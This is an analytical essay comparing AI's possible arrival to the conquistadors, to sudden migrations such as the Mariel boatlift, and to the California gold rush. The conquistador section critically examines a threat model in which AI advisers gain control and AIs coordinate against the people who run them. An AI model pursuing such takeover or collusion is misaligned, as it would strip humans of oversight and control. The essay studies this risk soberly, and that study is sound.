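In his 2020 conquistador essay, Kokotajlo discusses three commanders who had far fewer people than the defenders they attacked. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo calls them successful only in the sense that they got what they wanted. He uses them to argue against a view he had heard from other researchers, that nobody could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined.

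| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Advantages besides weapons | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cortés | About 500 at the landing, 1,000 at the final siege | An empire of several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 local allies; smallpox | Two years (1519–21) |
| Pizarro | 168 | An empire much larger than the Aztecs' | A civil war, an epidemic, a captured emperor | Months to gain the upper hand, forty years to complete control (1532–72) |
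| Afonso | Usually about 1,000 | Rich states, some with more cannon than he had | Local allies; support from Portugal | Seven years (1506–13), for ports only |

Cortés landed in April 1519 with 13 horses and a few cannon, in defiance of the Spanish governor. He marched to the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people on an island in a lake, and took the emperor hostage. When the governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards, who fled at night with heavy losses. Cortés took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and gathered allies. He returned in May 1521 to besiege the capital, which fell that August.

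Pizarro copied part of this plan. He approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, then ambushed the emperor's escort and held him prisoner. For months the Spaniards gave orders through their captive, and after killing him they ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

Afonso's success is the hardest of the three to explain by weapons alone, because his opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more of it than he did.

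Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doubts that it was the whole cause. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports along the African coast. The emperors had never met anyone who behaved like this, and let armed strangers get close to them.

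He infers from these cases that a small force can sometimes take over a large region even if it starts with very little power, knows little about the place, quarrels internally, and has only somewhat better technology and cunning than the defenders. An AI might therefore need only better software for drones, hacking and propaganda, plus an advantage in cunning like Cortés's, rather than miraculous weapons. He also suggests replacing the usual picture of humans fighting robots with one in which some humans, advised by AI, defeat the others and then find that their advisers are in charge.

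By his own chronology, though, one of the three conquests was slow. Pizarro captured the emperor in an afternoon, but Manco Inca's followers still had a chance of winning several years later, and Spain did not secure the country until 1572. "Displacement time" here depends on whether we count until the old ruler loses control or until the new one has it.

### How much did disease do?

The best-developed criticism of the argument is that the two American empires fell to smallpox and other diseases from Europe, to which Europeans had some immunity and the people of the Americas had none. An epidemic reached Peru before Pizarro did, and around 1526 it killed the Inca emperor, much of his court and then his chosen heir. Two surviving sons fought a civil war over the succession, and Pizarro met the winner, who was on his way home from the war. The critic also pointed to Africa, where the local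 population had immunity and malaria killed Europeans. European states conquered most of the continent only in the late nineteenth century, once they had quinine.

Kokotajlo's first reply was that disease did nothing for Afonso. His second was a calculation. Suppose the defenders began 10,000 times as strong as the attackers, and disease destroyed 90% of their strength. They would still be

10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000

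times as strong, so the attackers' victory would need almost as much explaining as before. The critic replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses much more than nine-tenths of its power, because nobody knows who is in command, fields go untended and many survivors are ill. A third participant tried to put the disagreement into numbers, and suggested that the critic had in mind a loss of 99.9% or more. In that case the defenders would be only

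10,000 × 0.001 = 10

times as strong, and a well-armed force with some allies might beat them without any special cunning.

Smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés, after he had taken the emperor hostage, and it also killed many of his allies. Kokotajlo takes this as evidence that disease played a fairly minor part. But Cortés lost everything he had gained before the epidemic when he fled Tenochtitlán. His successful siege came after smallpox had swept through the city and killed the next emperor. Disease played a more direct part in Peru, where the epidemic probably caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

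Kokotajlo, who had written the essay from encyclopedia articles, at first weakened his conclusion by adding that it applied "in times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the addition and said his original claims had been right. The weaker version still looks safer for the two American cases. It is also still a significant claim, because civil wars and epidemics are common enough that a patient attacker could wait for one.

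### Allies, ships and missing failures

At the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards made up little more than 1% of his army, or half of 1% if the larger estimate of 200,000 allies is right. The opposing army was about the same size as his. The conquest in 1521 therefore looks more like a war between two large coalitions, one of them led by a small foreign group, than like 500 men defeating an empire. Kokotajlo includes the allies in his account and fairly treats winning them over as part of the skill. But the Tlaxcalans already hated the Aztecs, and no amount of skill would have produced such an army in a country where the rulers had no enemies.

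The Spaniards' real achievement was taking control of the whole region afterwards, breaking the treaties they had signed with their allies. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler managed to do the same to them by playing one group of Spaniards against another. A reader answered that this did sometimes happen in Brazil and parts of Africa, where the lack of a central government also made a quick takeover impossible. An invader can rule an empire by seizing its emperor only if people are used to obeying one.

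Other readers thought that Kokotajlo had underestimated the weapons. One quoted a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia, mainly because it lacked horses, metal axes and disciplined pike formations. On this view, even a Roman legion would have had a crushing advantage in the Americas. The same historian considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo saw no strong conflict with his own account, in which technology is the main factor. But his lesson for AI depends on the technological advantage having been modest, so Afonso's success is a poor example if his ships were practically unbeatable.

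Afonso also took ports and left the empires behind them alone, as the critic of the disease argument pointed out. Kokotajlo replied that one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and a much larger army than Afonso had, so it was fighting for its survival. Another reader suggested that for a large inland empire, a lost port may not have been worth a long war at sea, and Kokotajlo promised to look into it. The capture of Malacca is still good evidence that a small force can displace a much larger power, but Afonso never displaced one of the large empires.

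Kokotajlo expected the complaint that he had picked three lucky winners. He replied that he began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and only then found Afonso, of whom he had never heard. Three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. He also argued that the conquistadors had few failures to weigh against their successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas.

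The prediction counts in his favour, but he was looking for another success, and he would have found failures too if he had looked for them. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who failed to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto, who had grown rich with Pizarro in Peru, spent three years marching through what is now the south-eastern United States and died there without finding an empire to seize. Both men had Spanish steel, horses and experience, but no central ruler to capture or large coalition to join, which suggests that these mattered at least as much as cunning did.

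Kokotajlo later offered a counterexample. In the 1850s American warships forced Japan to open its ports, but Japan then built a modern army and economy without falling under foreign rule. He thought the gap in technology was at least as great as in the earlier cases. But the Japanese government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders, had warning of the American expedition, and kept its leader away from the visitors. He did not want to rely too heavily on this explanation, and suspected that Japanese unity or American restraint mattered more. If he is right that experience helped Japan, the case supports his view of why the emperors fell. It also means that a defender who has studied earlier takeovers is harder to surprise.

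### Did conquest come before growth?

The slow growth of output per person is one of the main arguments for expecting a slow transition. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, replies that growth may start too late to serve as a warning. He argues that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before AI visibly affects world output.

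His historical evidence is the order of events between 1500 and 1850. By 1700 European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing at roughly its old pace. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up substantially only around 1850. Anyone using faster growth as a sign of European domination would have recognized that domination about a century and a half too late.

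He gives several reasons why AI might follow the same order. Speeding up the world economy means designing new products, building factories and competing with established firms, which takes years. Taking over a government might take less time. Cost could also matter, because an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers but might be worth the price to a political faction that wants advice.

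One critic disputed the claim that nothing unusual was happening to growth before 1700. He used population, for which the records are better than for output, and pointed out that Britain's had been growing at about 0.14% a year. That sounds tiny. It is enough to double a population in 500 years, though, and if the world had kept it up from 5000 BC to AD 1000, the number of people would have multiplied by

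1.0014^6000 ≈ 4,400.

Common estimates put the real increase over those 6,000 years at around fiftyfold, or about 0.065% a year. Britain was already growing at twice that rate, and the acceleration had begun while the conquests were still under way.

Kokotajlo answered that his own figures for world output contained earlier periods of equal or faster growth, so an observer in 1700 might have dismissed the change as noise or recovery from plagues. The critic thought the unusual part was sustaining such a rate for centuries. In modern terms, he said, it would be as if American output doubled in fifteen years and then again in seven, with events becoming plainly strange during the second doubling. The critic would not find that surprising, and he wondered whether the two disagreed about much. Kokotajlo ended by saying that the history supported his view less than he had thought.

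Both sides can be right about the dates. World figures are also a poor measure for this purpose, because the fall of the Aztec empire was a catastrophe in Mexico but barely changed a total that included China and India.

It is harder to explain why AI should repeat this order, with conquest before growth. Europeans conquered with ships, horses and guns, while the later growth came from steam engines, coal and factories, so it isn't surprising that the two happened at different times. With AI, the same systems might bring both. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and suggests another reading in which computers and the internet correspond to the ships and AI to the steam engine. In that reading, the conquest has already happened and growth comes next.

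### What an AI would need

In all these cases the winner was an organised rival that did not need the loser's consent. The same could happen with AI. A company that uses AI to write contracts doesn't need permission from the law firms whose clients it takes, and an army wouldn't need its enemy's approval to use AI advisers.

AIs are less certain to have common aims. The conquistadors fought one another, and Pizarro's men had a civil war in the middle of their conquest. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs could also compete fiercely and still take over, because he expects them to be good at coordinating. But the Spaniards agreed on the main point, that Spaniards should rule Mexico and Peru. AIs trained by different companies for different customers may have no such shared aim. Someone who uses the conquistadors as a precedent has to show that these AIs would side with each other against the people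 who run them.

Supplies are a larger obstacle. Cortés could feed his men on local maize, but an AI runs on electricity and specialised chips in buildings that somebody owns. It cannot seize a power station as soldiers seize a granary unless people or machines act for it. In that respect it is closer to the German tanks in the Europe of 1910. Its advantage over the tanks is that the data centres already exist, and their owners have commercial reasons to keep supplying them as long as the AI seems useful.

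It would therefore need allies, at least at first, and they would have to agree to help. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés for several weeks in 1519 before they decided that he could help them against the Aztecs. Without their help, he would have returned to Tenochtitlán in 1521 with about a thousand men, if he returned at all.

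## How quickly does an economy absorb a sudden arrival of workers?

For most of the economy, immigration is a closer comparison to the arrival of AI workers than conquest is. Conquerors can take over a country without its people's consent, but most immigrants need somebody to hire them, and a company that sold the services of AI workers would need willing customers too.

In the immigrant comparison of 2024, the newcomer does most of the adapting. An electrician who moves from Leeds to Bristol finds out which firms are hiring, learns where to buy parts and asks questions, and he may be earning within a fortnight. The reader who made the comparison also noted that one kind of brain can learn to farm, drive a lorry or design a building. If developers found a learning method that general, they wouldn't need a separate invention for each industry, and AI could enter many industries at about the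 same time.

### Odd jobs and trading desks

Another reader doubted that the typical immigrant integrates much within weeks or months. The reader accepted that someone of high rank at home might move abroad and soon run an important trading desk at JP Morgan, but put such people in the top 0.01%. When another participant answered that immigrants have to work to eat, the reader replied that anyone in a rich country can eat by doing odd jobs. The other participant then asked what we would observe if immigrants did integrate deeply within months.

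One reasonable measure of absorption is how long newcomers' pay takes to match that of local people with the same education and experience. The economist Barry Chiswick estimated in 1978 that immigrant men in the United States took ten to fifteen years to catch up. The true time was probably longer, because he compared people who had arrived at different times, and the earlier arrivals had come with more skills.

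*Linking Empirical Evidence to Theory* (Dustmann and Schönberg, 2025), a review of research on immigration and jobs, describes how immigrants often start in work below their qualifications, which economists call downgrading. Recent immigrants to Britain were overrepresented in the lower 60% of the wage distribution compared with natives, although their education and experience suggested they would be scarce there. Employers may not recognise a foreign qualification at first, and some skills don't transfer between countries.

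The objection is right about typical immigrants, who find a job much sooner than they find one they trained for. But the original comparison was with a newcomer who already knows the local language and customs, more like the electrician from Leeds than a doctor from Damascus. Such a newcomer avoids several of the usual causes of delay.

An AI might write perfect English on its first day, like the electrician, but lack the necessary paperwork, like the doctor. It could have no licence to prescribe drugs, no references and nobody to sue if it made a mistake. An AI able to run the trading desk could therefore spend its first years on less skilled work, such as drafting the desk's emails.

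### A hundred thousand people in six weeks

On 20 April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to leave could go from the port of Mariel. The first boats reached Florida three days later, and by 3 June more than 100,000 people had arrived. About 125,000 came in total, and roughly half settled in Miami. Immigrants usually choose cities where jobs are plentiful and wages are rising, which makes it hard to tell what effect they have on wages, but the timing of this arrival depended on Castro's decision rather than on Miami's job market.

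*The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card, 1989) estimated that the boatlift added about 45,000 people to Miami's labour force, an increase of 7%. Card used a government survey to compare Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa-St Petersburg from 1979 to 1985. He found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cubans, even the less skilled. Unemployment in Miami rose from 5.0% in April 1980 to 7.1% in July, but it followed a similar path in the rest of Florida and the country.

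The new arrivals had a harder time. The rise in Cuban unemployment during 1980 and 1981 is consistent with an unemployment rate of around 20% among them. In 1984 they still earned 18% less than other Cubans of the same sex, education and experience.

Miami was unusually well prepared to employ the people who arrived by boat in a matter of weeks. More than a third of its residents were foreign-born, many people spoke Spanish, and its clothing factories and service businesses had grown up around earlier immigrants over the previous two decades.

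People who might otherwise have moved to Miami also seem to have gone elsewhere. The city's population grew by 2.5% a year in the 1970s, but by only 1.4% a year after the spring of 1980. By 1986 the county's population was about what forecasters had predicted before the boatlift in their low-growth scenario. Miami therefore coped with 7% more workers partly because, within a few years, it had few more than it would have had anyway. If AI workers arrived in every city at once, job seekers would have no unaffected city to choose instead.

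Much of the arrival's effect on Miami also does not show up in wages or unemployment. In May 1980 rioting in several black neighbourhoods lasted three days and killed 13 people. The official inquiry blamed longstanding grievances but named competition with the refugees for jobs as an important background factor.

### Why the Mariel estimates differ

George Borjas challenged Card's result almost three decades later in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*. About 60% of the arrivals had not finished high school, so the boatlift increased the number of high-school dropouts in Miami's labour force by 18%, but each of the better-educated groups by only 3 to 5%. Borjas found that dropouts' wages fell by 10 to 30% and didn't fully recover until 1990.

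He also objected to Card's comparison cities. Card had chosen them partly because their economies grew at about the same rate as Miami's between 1976 and 1984, a period that includes years after the boatlift. If the boatlift had slowed Miami's economy, this method would tend to pick cities that had slowed for other reasons, which would hide the harm to Miami. In the late 1970s, before the boatlift, employment grew by 15.3% in Miami but by only 6.9% in Card's four cities.

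In *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, Peri and Yasenov (2015) chose comparison cities using synthetic control, a technique for finding a weighted mixture of other cities that closely matched Miami before the boatlift. If a mixture of 30% of one city and 70% of another had tracked Miami's wages throughout the 1970s, for instance, the mixture's wages in the 1980s would be a fair guess at Miami's wages without the boatlift. In the revised version of their study, they looked at dropouts, as Borjas did, but found no significant difference between Miami and the mixture.

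| Study | Whose wages | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card | Non-Cuban workers at all levels of skill | Four cities with similar growth from 1976 to 1984 | Virtually no effect |
| Borjas | Non-Hispanic male dropouts aged 25 to 59 | Several sets of cities, most of them chosen for similar conditions before 1980 | A fall of 10 to 30%, with recovery by 1990 |
| Peri and Yasenov | Non-Cuban dropouts of both sexes aged 19 to 65 | A weighted mixture of cities that matched Miami in the 1970s | No significant effect |

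Much of the disagreement comes from sample size. Borjas's main survey included only about 20 men a year in Miami who fit his criteria during the 1980s. Peri and Yasenov preferred a larger survey, which gave them around 150 men and women a year. They also divided the dropouts into 27 overlapping groups by sex, age and ethnicity, and found that average wages in the small groups fluctuated throughout the 1970s and 1980s. A large fall after 1980 looks less remarkable if the same averages often changed sharply in years without a boatlift.

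Borjas kept his sample narrow because the proportion of women in the workforce was changing and many of the non-Cuban Hispanics had arrived after 1980. Including either group could have hidden a fall in the wages of the men already there.

Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, then found that the racial make-up of the smallest samples changed sharply between the years before and after the boatlift, for reasons unrelated to the boatlift. Suppose a survey covers 20 men, of whom ten earn $300 a week and ten, from a group that faces discrimination, earn $200. The average is $250. If the next survey happens to reach five men from the better-paid group and fifteen from the other, the measured average falls by 10%, to $225, although nobody's pay has changed.

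That explanation makes Borjas's large fall hard to accept, but the wages of Miami's dropouts may still have fallen by a few per cent, which could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size. On the question of speed, the two sides are closer than they seem. Miami absorbed the newcomers almost at once if Card is right, and in about ten years if Borjas is.

### Other sudden arrivals

Emigrants from the Soviet Union increased Israel's population by 12% in the early 1990s. This shock was proportionally larger than Miami's and affected a whole country, but it was spread over about five years. The economist Rachel Friedberg found that Israelis' wages grew more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants. But immigrants may have ended up in occupations that were already doing badly. When she used the immigrants' former jobs in the Soviet Union to predict which Israelis they would compete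 with, she found no harm to Israeli workers.

About 900,000 people moved to France after Algeria became independent in 1962. In a 1992 study, Jennifer Hunt compared French regions that received different numbers of them and estimated that wages fell by about 0.8% for each percentage point the newcomers added to the labour force.

Researchers have disputed several of these results. Clemens and Hunt trace some of the conflict to a mistake in arithmetic. Immigrants tend to choose prosperous places, which distorts comparisons between places, so economists often predict how many will go to a place from how many went there in the past. If they divide both the predicted and actual numbers by the same figure, such as the local workforce, the two results can rise and fall together even when the prediction is worthless, because both tend to be larger where the workforce is small. Clemens and Hunt conclude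 that refugee waves have had little effect on the average native worker.

After the Iron Curtain fell, Czech workers began commuting to jobs in German border towns. Their arrival is particularly useful to study because researchers could follow individual Germans from year to year. A 2024 study by Dustmann, Schönberg and two colleagues found that for each percentage point the Czechs added to local employment, the number of Germans working in the area was 0.87% lower after three years, or nearly one fewer German for every Czech. Few Germans lost their jobs. Employers mainly hired fewer Germans than they otherwise would have, so the loss fell mostly on people who did not already work at these firms when the Czechs arrived.

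Average wages in the border towns barely moved. But Germans who stayed in work there throughout earned about 0.19% less after three years, and 0.24% less after five, for each percentage point of Czech workers. The average didn't show this because lower-paid Germans were more likely to drop out of local employment, which raised the average pay of those who remained. In Miami, a change in who was sampled probably had the opposite effect, making wages appear to fall when they hadn't.

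If AI had the same effect, existing staff could keep their jobs for years while school-leavers struggled to get their first, and very little of this would appear in redundancy figures.

Most of these newcomers did fairly ordinary jobs, and highly skilled arrivals are a better match for the AI that people argue about. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians then became more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or leave academia, and they published less. Dustmann and Schönberg suggest that universities and journals cannot easily expand, so a newcomer who gets a job or publishes a paper takes a place that would have gone to someone else. By contrast, when Switzerland opened its border regions to commuters, many of them highly skilled, wages and employment rose for highly skilled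 Swiss workers, apparently because firms there became more innovative and could grow.

Long-run evidence can also differ from evidence from the first few years. Germans who fled or were expelled from eastern Europe after 1945 settled in some West German towns in much greater numbers than in others. Seventy years later, the towns that received more of them had higher productivity and wages.

Dustmann and Schönberg report that economists have reached little consensus on how much immigration affects wages, partly because their studies measure different things. A study that compares dropouts with graduates in the same city can show that dropouts did worse than graduates, but not whether either group was worse off than before. Studies that compare whole regions can show this, and their estimates range from a wage cut of nearly 1% for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share to no effect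 or a small gain.

### What happens to wages in theory

A simple model helps to explain why wages might fall after a sudden arrival and why they might recover. Let *K* be capital, which means equipment and buildings, and let *L* be the number of workers. Output is

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3).

If employers compete for workers, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

*w* = (2/3) × (*K*/*L*)^(1/3).

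The wage therefore depends on how much equipment there is for each worker. If the labour force grows by 7%, as Miami's did, and nobody adds any equipment, the wage becomes

1.07^(−1/3) ≈ 0.978

times what it was, a fall of about 2%. If the number of workers grows tenfold, the wage becomes

10^(−1/3) ≈ 0.464

times what it was, a fall of about 54%. Ten bakers who share one oven bake more than one baker does, but each extra baker adds less than the one before.

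The owner of the oven gains a lot from this. With ten times as many workers, output and the income from each unit of capital both rise 4.6-fold, which gives investors a strong reason to build more ovens. Once capital has also grown tenfold, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage returns to its original level.

How long that takes depends on where the capital comes from. Miami could attract money from the rest of the United States, but if the number of workers rose tenfold everywhere, the world would have to produce the new capital itself. Suppose it always invests the same share of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. If capital was steady before the arrival, the wage after *t* years, as a fraction of its old level, is

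√(1 − 0.785 × e^(−*t*/30)).

It starts at 46% and reaches 66% after ten years, 77% after twenty and 89% after forty. Real investors would probably save and build more when returns were so high, and AI workers might help build the factories, so the recovery could be much faster. But it would have to be several times faster for someone aged 50 at the start to count on seeing it before retirement.

Dustmann and Schönberg give a more general formula for cases between fixed capital and unlimited capital. If capital receives a share α of output, and its price has to rise by λ% to attract 1% more of it, then 1% more labour changes the average wage by

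−αλ / (1 − α + λ) per cent.

When λ is zero, investors supply all the capital that employers want at the old price, and wages don't fall. When λ is extremely large, capital is fixed and wages fall by α%, or a third of 1% in the model above. When λ is 1, they fall by a fifth of 1%.

Nobody knows which value of λ to use. Dustmann and Schönberg found no study that had tried to measure it directly for a local economy, so researchers choose a value, and their choice can determine the result. In 2003, Borjas calculated that immigration had cut American wages by 3.2% between 1980 and 2000, assuming that capital was fixed. Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri later let capital adjust completely and found small gains for natives between 1990 and 2006. They also assumed that immigrants and natives with the same schooling and experience do somewhat different work, whereas Borjas had treated them as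 interchangeable.

The model also leaves things out. Hunt's estimate for France is more than twice the largest fall in wages possible in the model with a capital share of one third. The model also assumes that all workers are alike, but newcomers may compete with only some of them. If dropouts arrive and capital adjusts fully, wages fall for local dropouts and rise for better-educated workers, who have more people to do the work that supports theirs. AI that did office work could similarly cut the pay of accountants and raise the pay of builders.

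Firms also respond by changing how they produce. *Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) studied about 3,000 Danish firms between 1995 and 2019. For years, the Danish government had assigned refugees to towns without regard to local economic conditions, and later arrivals often joined people from the same country. Where the share of non-Western migrants among local workers rose by one percentage point, firms became 7% less likely to adopt robots.

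American farmers did the reverse in the 1960s, when the government ended a programme that had brought in nearly half a million Mexican farm workers. Conditions for American farm workers did not improve, and one explanation is that farmers bought machines instead. Employers in both countries seem to have treated migrants and machines as substitutes. This supports the basic comparison of AI with immigration, although a Danish factory robot could do far fewer jobs than the migrant it replaced.

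### How AI workers would differ from migrants

In 2025, Byrnes put AGIs in the place of immigrants in standard economics, drawing on the experience that economies grow to make use of extra people. The differences between people and software make the comparison less reassuring and, in some ways, less dramatic.

Raising and educating a migrant takes about twenty years, and employers can't hire more migrants than are willing to move. A company with a capable AI could run another copy on any free chip it had. If one copy worked out how a hospital organises its records, the company might be able to give that knowledge to thousands of others, so they wouldn't each have to learn it. Copying therefore tends to make the arrival of AI workers larger and faster than a migration. A tenfold increase in the number of workers is a reasonable case to consider for AI, though it would be absurd as a forecast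 of human migration.

The need for chips and electricity has the opposite effect, at least at first. Migrants can start work before anyone has built houses for them, as many did in Miami by staying with relatives, but an AI can't start work until somebody has built the data centre. In the wage model, human wages recover when investors buy more equipment for people to use. If investors spend money on data centres instead, they have less for the vans, workshops and machine tools that would make human workers more productive, and wages take longer to recover.

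Some economists think that the Mariel Cubans' own spending raised demand for local services enough to create much of the work they did. AI systems have no wages to spend. Firms that use them may cut prices, and the companies that own them may spend the profits, though possibly on chips from another country. The loss of local spending does little to change how fast firms would adopt AI, but it makes the result worse for local workers. The Czech commuters are the closest human example, since they lived across the border and could spend most of their pay there. Local employment of Germans fell by almost as much as the number of Czechs rose. That is consistent with weaker local spending hurting local workers, although the towns were small and other differences could explain it.

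Pay may be the most important difference. Migrants have to earn enough for food and rent, so if wages fall too low, newcomers go home or stop coming, and competition stops pushing wages down. An AI's earnings have to cover only its chips and power. If it could do an hour's bookkeeping for $2, a human bookkeeper could not charge much more than $2 for the same work, even after investors had had years to adjust. In the wage model, wages recover because extra capital makes each worker scarce again, but workers that can be copied cheaply may never become scarce. AI could therefore cause deeper and more lasting displacement than any of the migrations did. This applies only to work that AI can actually do, and only if it costs less than a person.

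The dispute over Byrnes's argument was mostly about why economists dismiss such scenarios. One critic said they mainly doubt that AI far more capable than people will exist within the next decade or so, a common view across universities. Byrnes replied that the date could not be the real disagreement, because people readily plan for the climate of 2050 or 2100, and anyone who expected such AI within fifty years would already be treating it as one of the most important facts about the future. An economist in the discussion agreed with him and thought the profession's training makes economists too ready to assume that new capital will always give people better jobs. The migration studies can't show when such AI will arrive, because they describe only what happens once capable newcomers are looking for work.

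Governments can also refuse entry. Castro opened the port of Mariel, but the boats could land only because the United States let them, and most countries admit far fewer migrants than would like to come. One participant in the 2024 exchange imagined that widespread hostility to immigration could turn into a worldwide ban on AI, though he didn't expect it to happen. A ban on AI workers would be harder to enforce than limits on immigration, because a firm can use an AI that runs in another country.

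## What did the California gold rush change quickly, and what slowly?

People who went to California in 1849 could start digging without a job offer or anyone's permission, whereas the Cubans who reached Miami in 1980 needed employers, and the American government could have turned their boats back. The gold rush therefore appeals as an analogy to those who expect AI to displace people suddenly, as in the 2024 remark about settlers arriving in a boomtown overnight. Towns did spring up that fast, but the native population shrank over decades, and its decline had begun long before the rush. Native people also suffered from laws and public spending, as well as from the crowds of miners.

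### From a sawmill to a state

James Marshall, a carpenter, found gold at John Sutter's mill on 24 January 1848. Nine days later, Mexico and the United States signed the treaty that ended their war and made California American territory. Apparently neither side knew about the gold when they signed.

*Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) describes how the news took most of 1848 to spread. A San Francisco newspaper printed the story in March, but few people left town. In May Sam Brannan began advertising the discovery in the city, hoping to bring customers to his store at Sutter's Fort. By the middle of June about three-quarters of San Francisco's 800 to 1,000 inhabitants had gone to the mines. The New York Herald ran the story in August, and President Polk confirmed it in December. Most migrants from the eastern states set out in the spring of 1849, more than a year after Marshall's find.

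*Wages in California during the Gold Rush* (Margo, 2000) cites estimates that 80,000 to 90,000 people a year arrived in California in 1849 and 1850. Clay and Wright think that by the end of 1850 about 3% of all American-born men aged 20 to 40 were there, and that only wars have moved young men faster.

Estimates of California's population before the rush, which leave out most native people, range from 3,000 to 15,000. The federal census of 1850 counted 93,000 people, and the state census of 1852 counted 264,000. San Francisco had 459 people in 1847 and about 34,000 in 1852.

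Margo calculated workers' wages from the payrolls of army forts, which hired local civilians before, during and after the rush. He adjusted the wages for changes in wholesale prices. The table shows his figures for common labourers beside the state's official estimates of gold output.

| Year | Gold output, $ million | Labourer's daily wage | Prices (1860 = 100) | Wage after allowing for prices (1860 = 100) |
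| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1847 | Negligible | $1.00 | 143 | 27 |
| 1848 (wage from June) | 0.2 | $4.00 | 125 | 122 |
| 1849 | 10.2 | $7.17 | 166 | 165 |
| 1850 | 41.3 | $4.20 | 167 | 96 |
| 1851 | 75.9 | $3.48 | 100 | 133 |
| 1852 | 81.3 | $3.32 | 131 | 97 |
| 1853 | 67.6 | $3.00 | 107 | 107 |
| 1854 | 69.4 | $2.59 | 101 | 98 |
| 1855 | 55.5 | $2.40 | 117 | 78 |

A labourer's pay bought about six times as much in 1849 as it had two years earlier. By 1850 wages had fallen by two-fifths while prices stayed high, so anyone who waited until then missed the peak. Gold output kept rising for two more years. Margo warns that his price index leaves out housing, so the early gains were probably smaller than these figures suggest.

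### The people who already lived there

The Oakland Museum of California teaches that about 300,000 native people lived in California in 1769, when the Spanish began founding missions there. About 150,000 remained in 1845 and fewer than 30,000 in 1870. By these figures, the population had fallen by half before the gold rush started. The missions forced native people to work, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Native Americans* (2026) attributes the deaths of nearly a third of the native population directly to the missions.

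The decline then became much faster. A population that shrinks at a steady rate from *P*₀ to *P*₁ in *t* years halves every

*t* × ln 2 / ln(*P*₀/*P*₁) years.

Between 1769 and 1845 the halving time was 76 years. Between 1845 and 1870 it was

25 × 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 11 years.

Nobody took a reliable count before the rush, so these rates are rough. In 1943 the physiologist Sherburne Cook estimated that about 134,000 people lived in most of the state before the missions, and he later raised his estimate to 310,000. Even that may be too low if European diseases spread to California ahead of the missionaries, as some scholars now believe. The 1845 figure is also uncertain. If the population that year was really 100,000, it then halved about every 14 years, which is still more than three times as fast as it declined before 1845.

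Erin Blakemore, writing for History.com, describes a much faster decline, with an estimated 100,000 native Californians dying in the first two years of the rush. That would leave only about 50,000 alive in 1850. That estimate is hard to reconcile with when the miners arrived, since only a few thousand were at work in the summer of 1848 and most of the newcomers came from the second half of 1849 onwards.

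Historian Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* documents who did the killing in California from 1846 to 1873. According to Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 native people in those years, while native Californians killed fewer than 1,500 others. Another Truthout article, *California's Indigenous History Is a Story of Genocide and Resistance*, attributes at least 6,460 killings to vigilantes, at least 1,680 to the US Army and its auxiliaries, and at least 1,340 to the state militia.

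The population fell by about 120,000, so the documented killings account for

9,492 / 120,000 ≈ 8% to 16,094 / 120,000 ≈ 13%

of the decline. The true share is probably higher, because many killings left no record. Disease, starvation, exposure and the loss of homes killed many of the rest, as Madley explained in a lecture that USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* describes. It would be a mistake to treat these as separate from the violence. A family that has fled its village in winter is more likely to go hungry, and hungry people are more likely to die of an infection.

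A committee of the state legislature described part of this process in 1860. It had investigated fighting in Mendocino County, outside the main goldfields. Most of its members concluded that settlers had destroyed the native people's means of feeding themselves, then murdered them in large numbers when they killed cattle to survive. The majority asked for better legal protection for native people, while a minority wanted the state to distribute native families among "responsible citizens" as servants.

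### Laws and public money

California's first legislature gave forced labour a legal basis in April 1850, before California became a state, by passing an Act for the Government and Protection of Indians. Johnston-Dodds (2002) sets out its terms in *Early California Laws and Policies Related to California Indians*. A white person could obtain custody of a native child and keep the child's earnings until 18 for boys and 15 for girls. Any resident could have a native adult arrested for "loitering", and a court could then auction up to four months of that person's unpaid labour. No court could convict a white man on a native witness's word. In 1860 the legislature allowed masters to keep some boys until they were 30. Legislators did not repeal the whole act until 1937.

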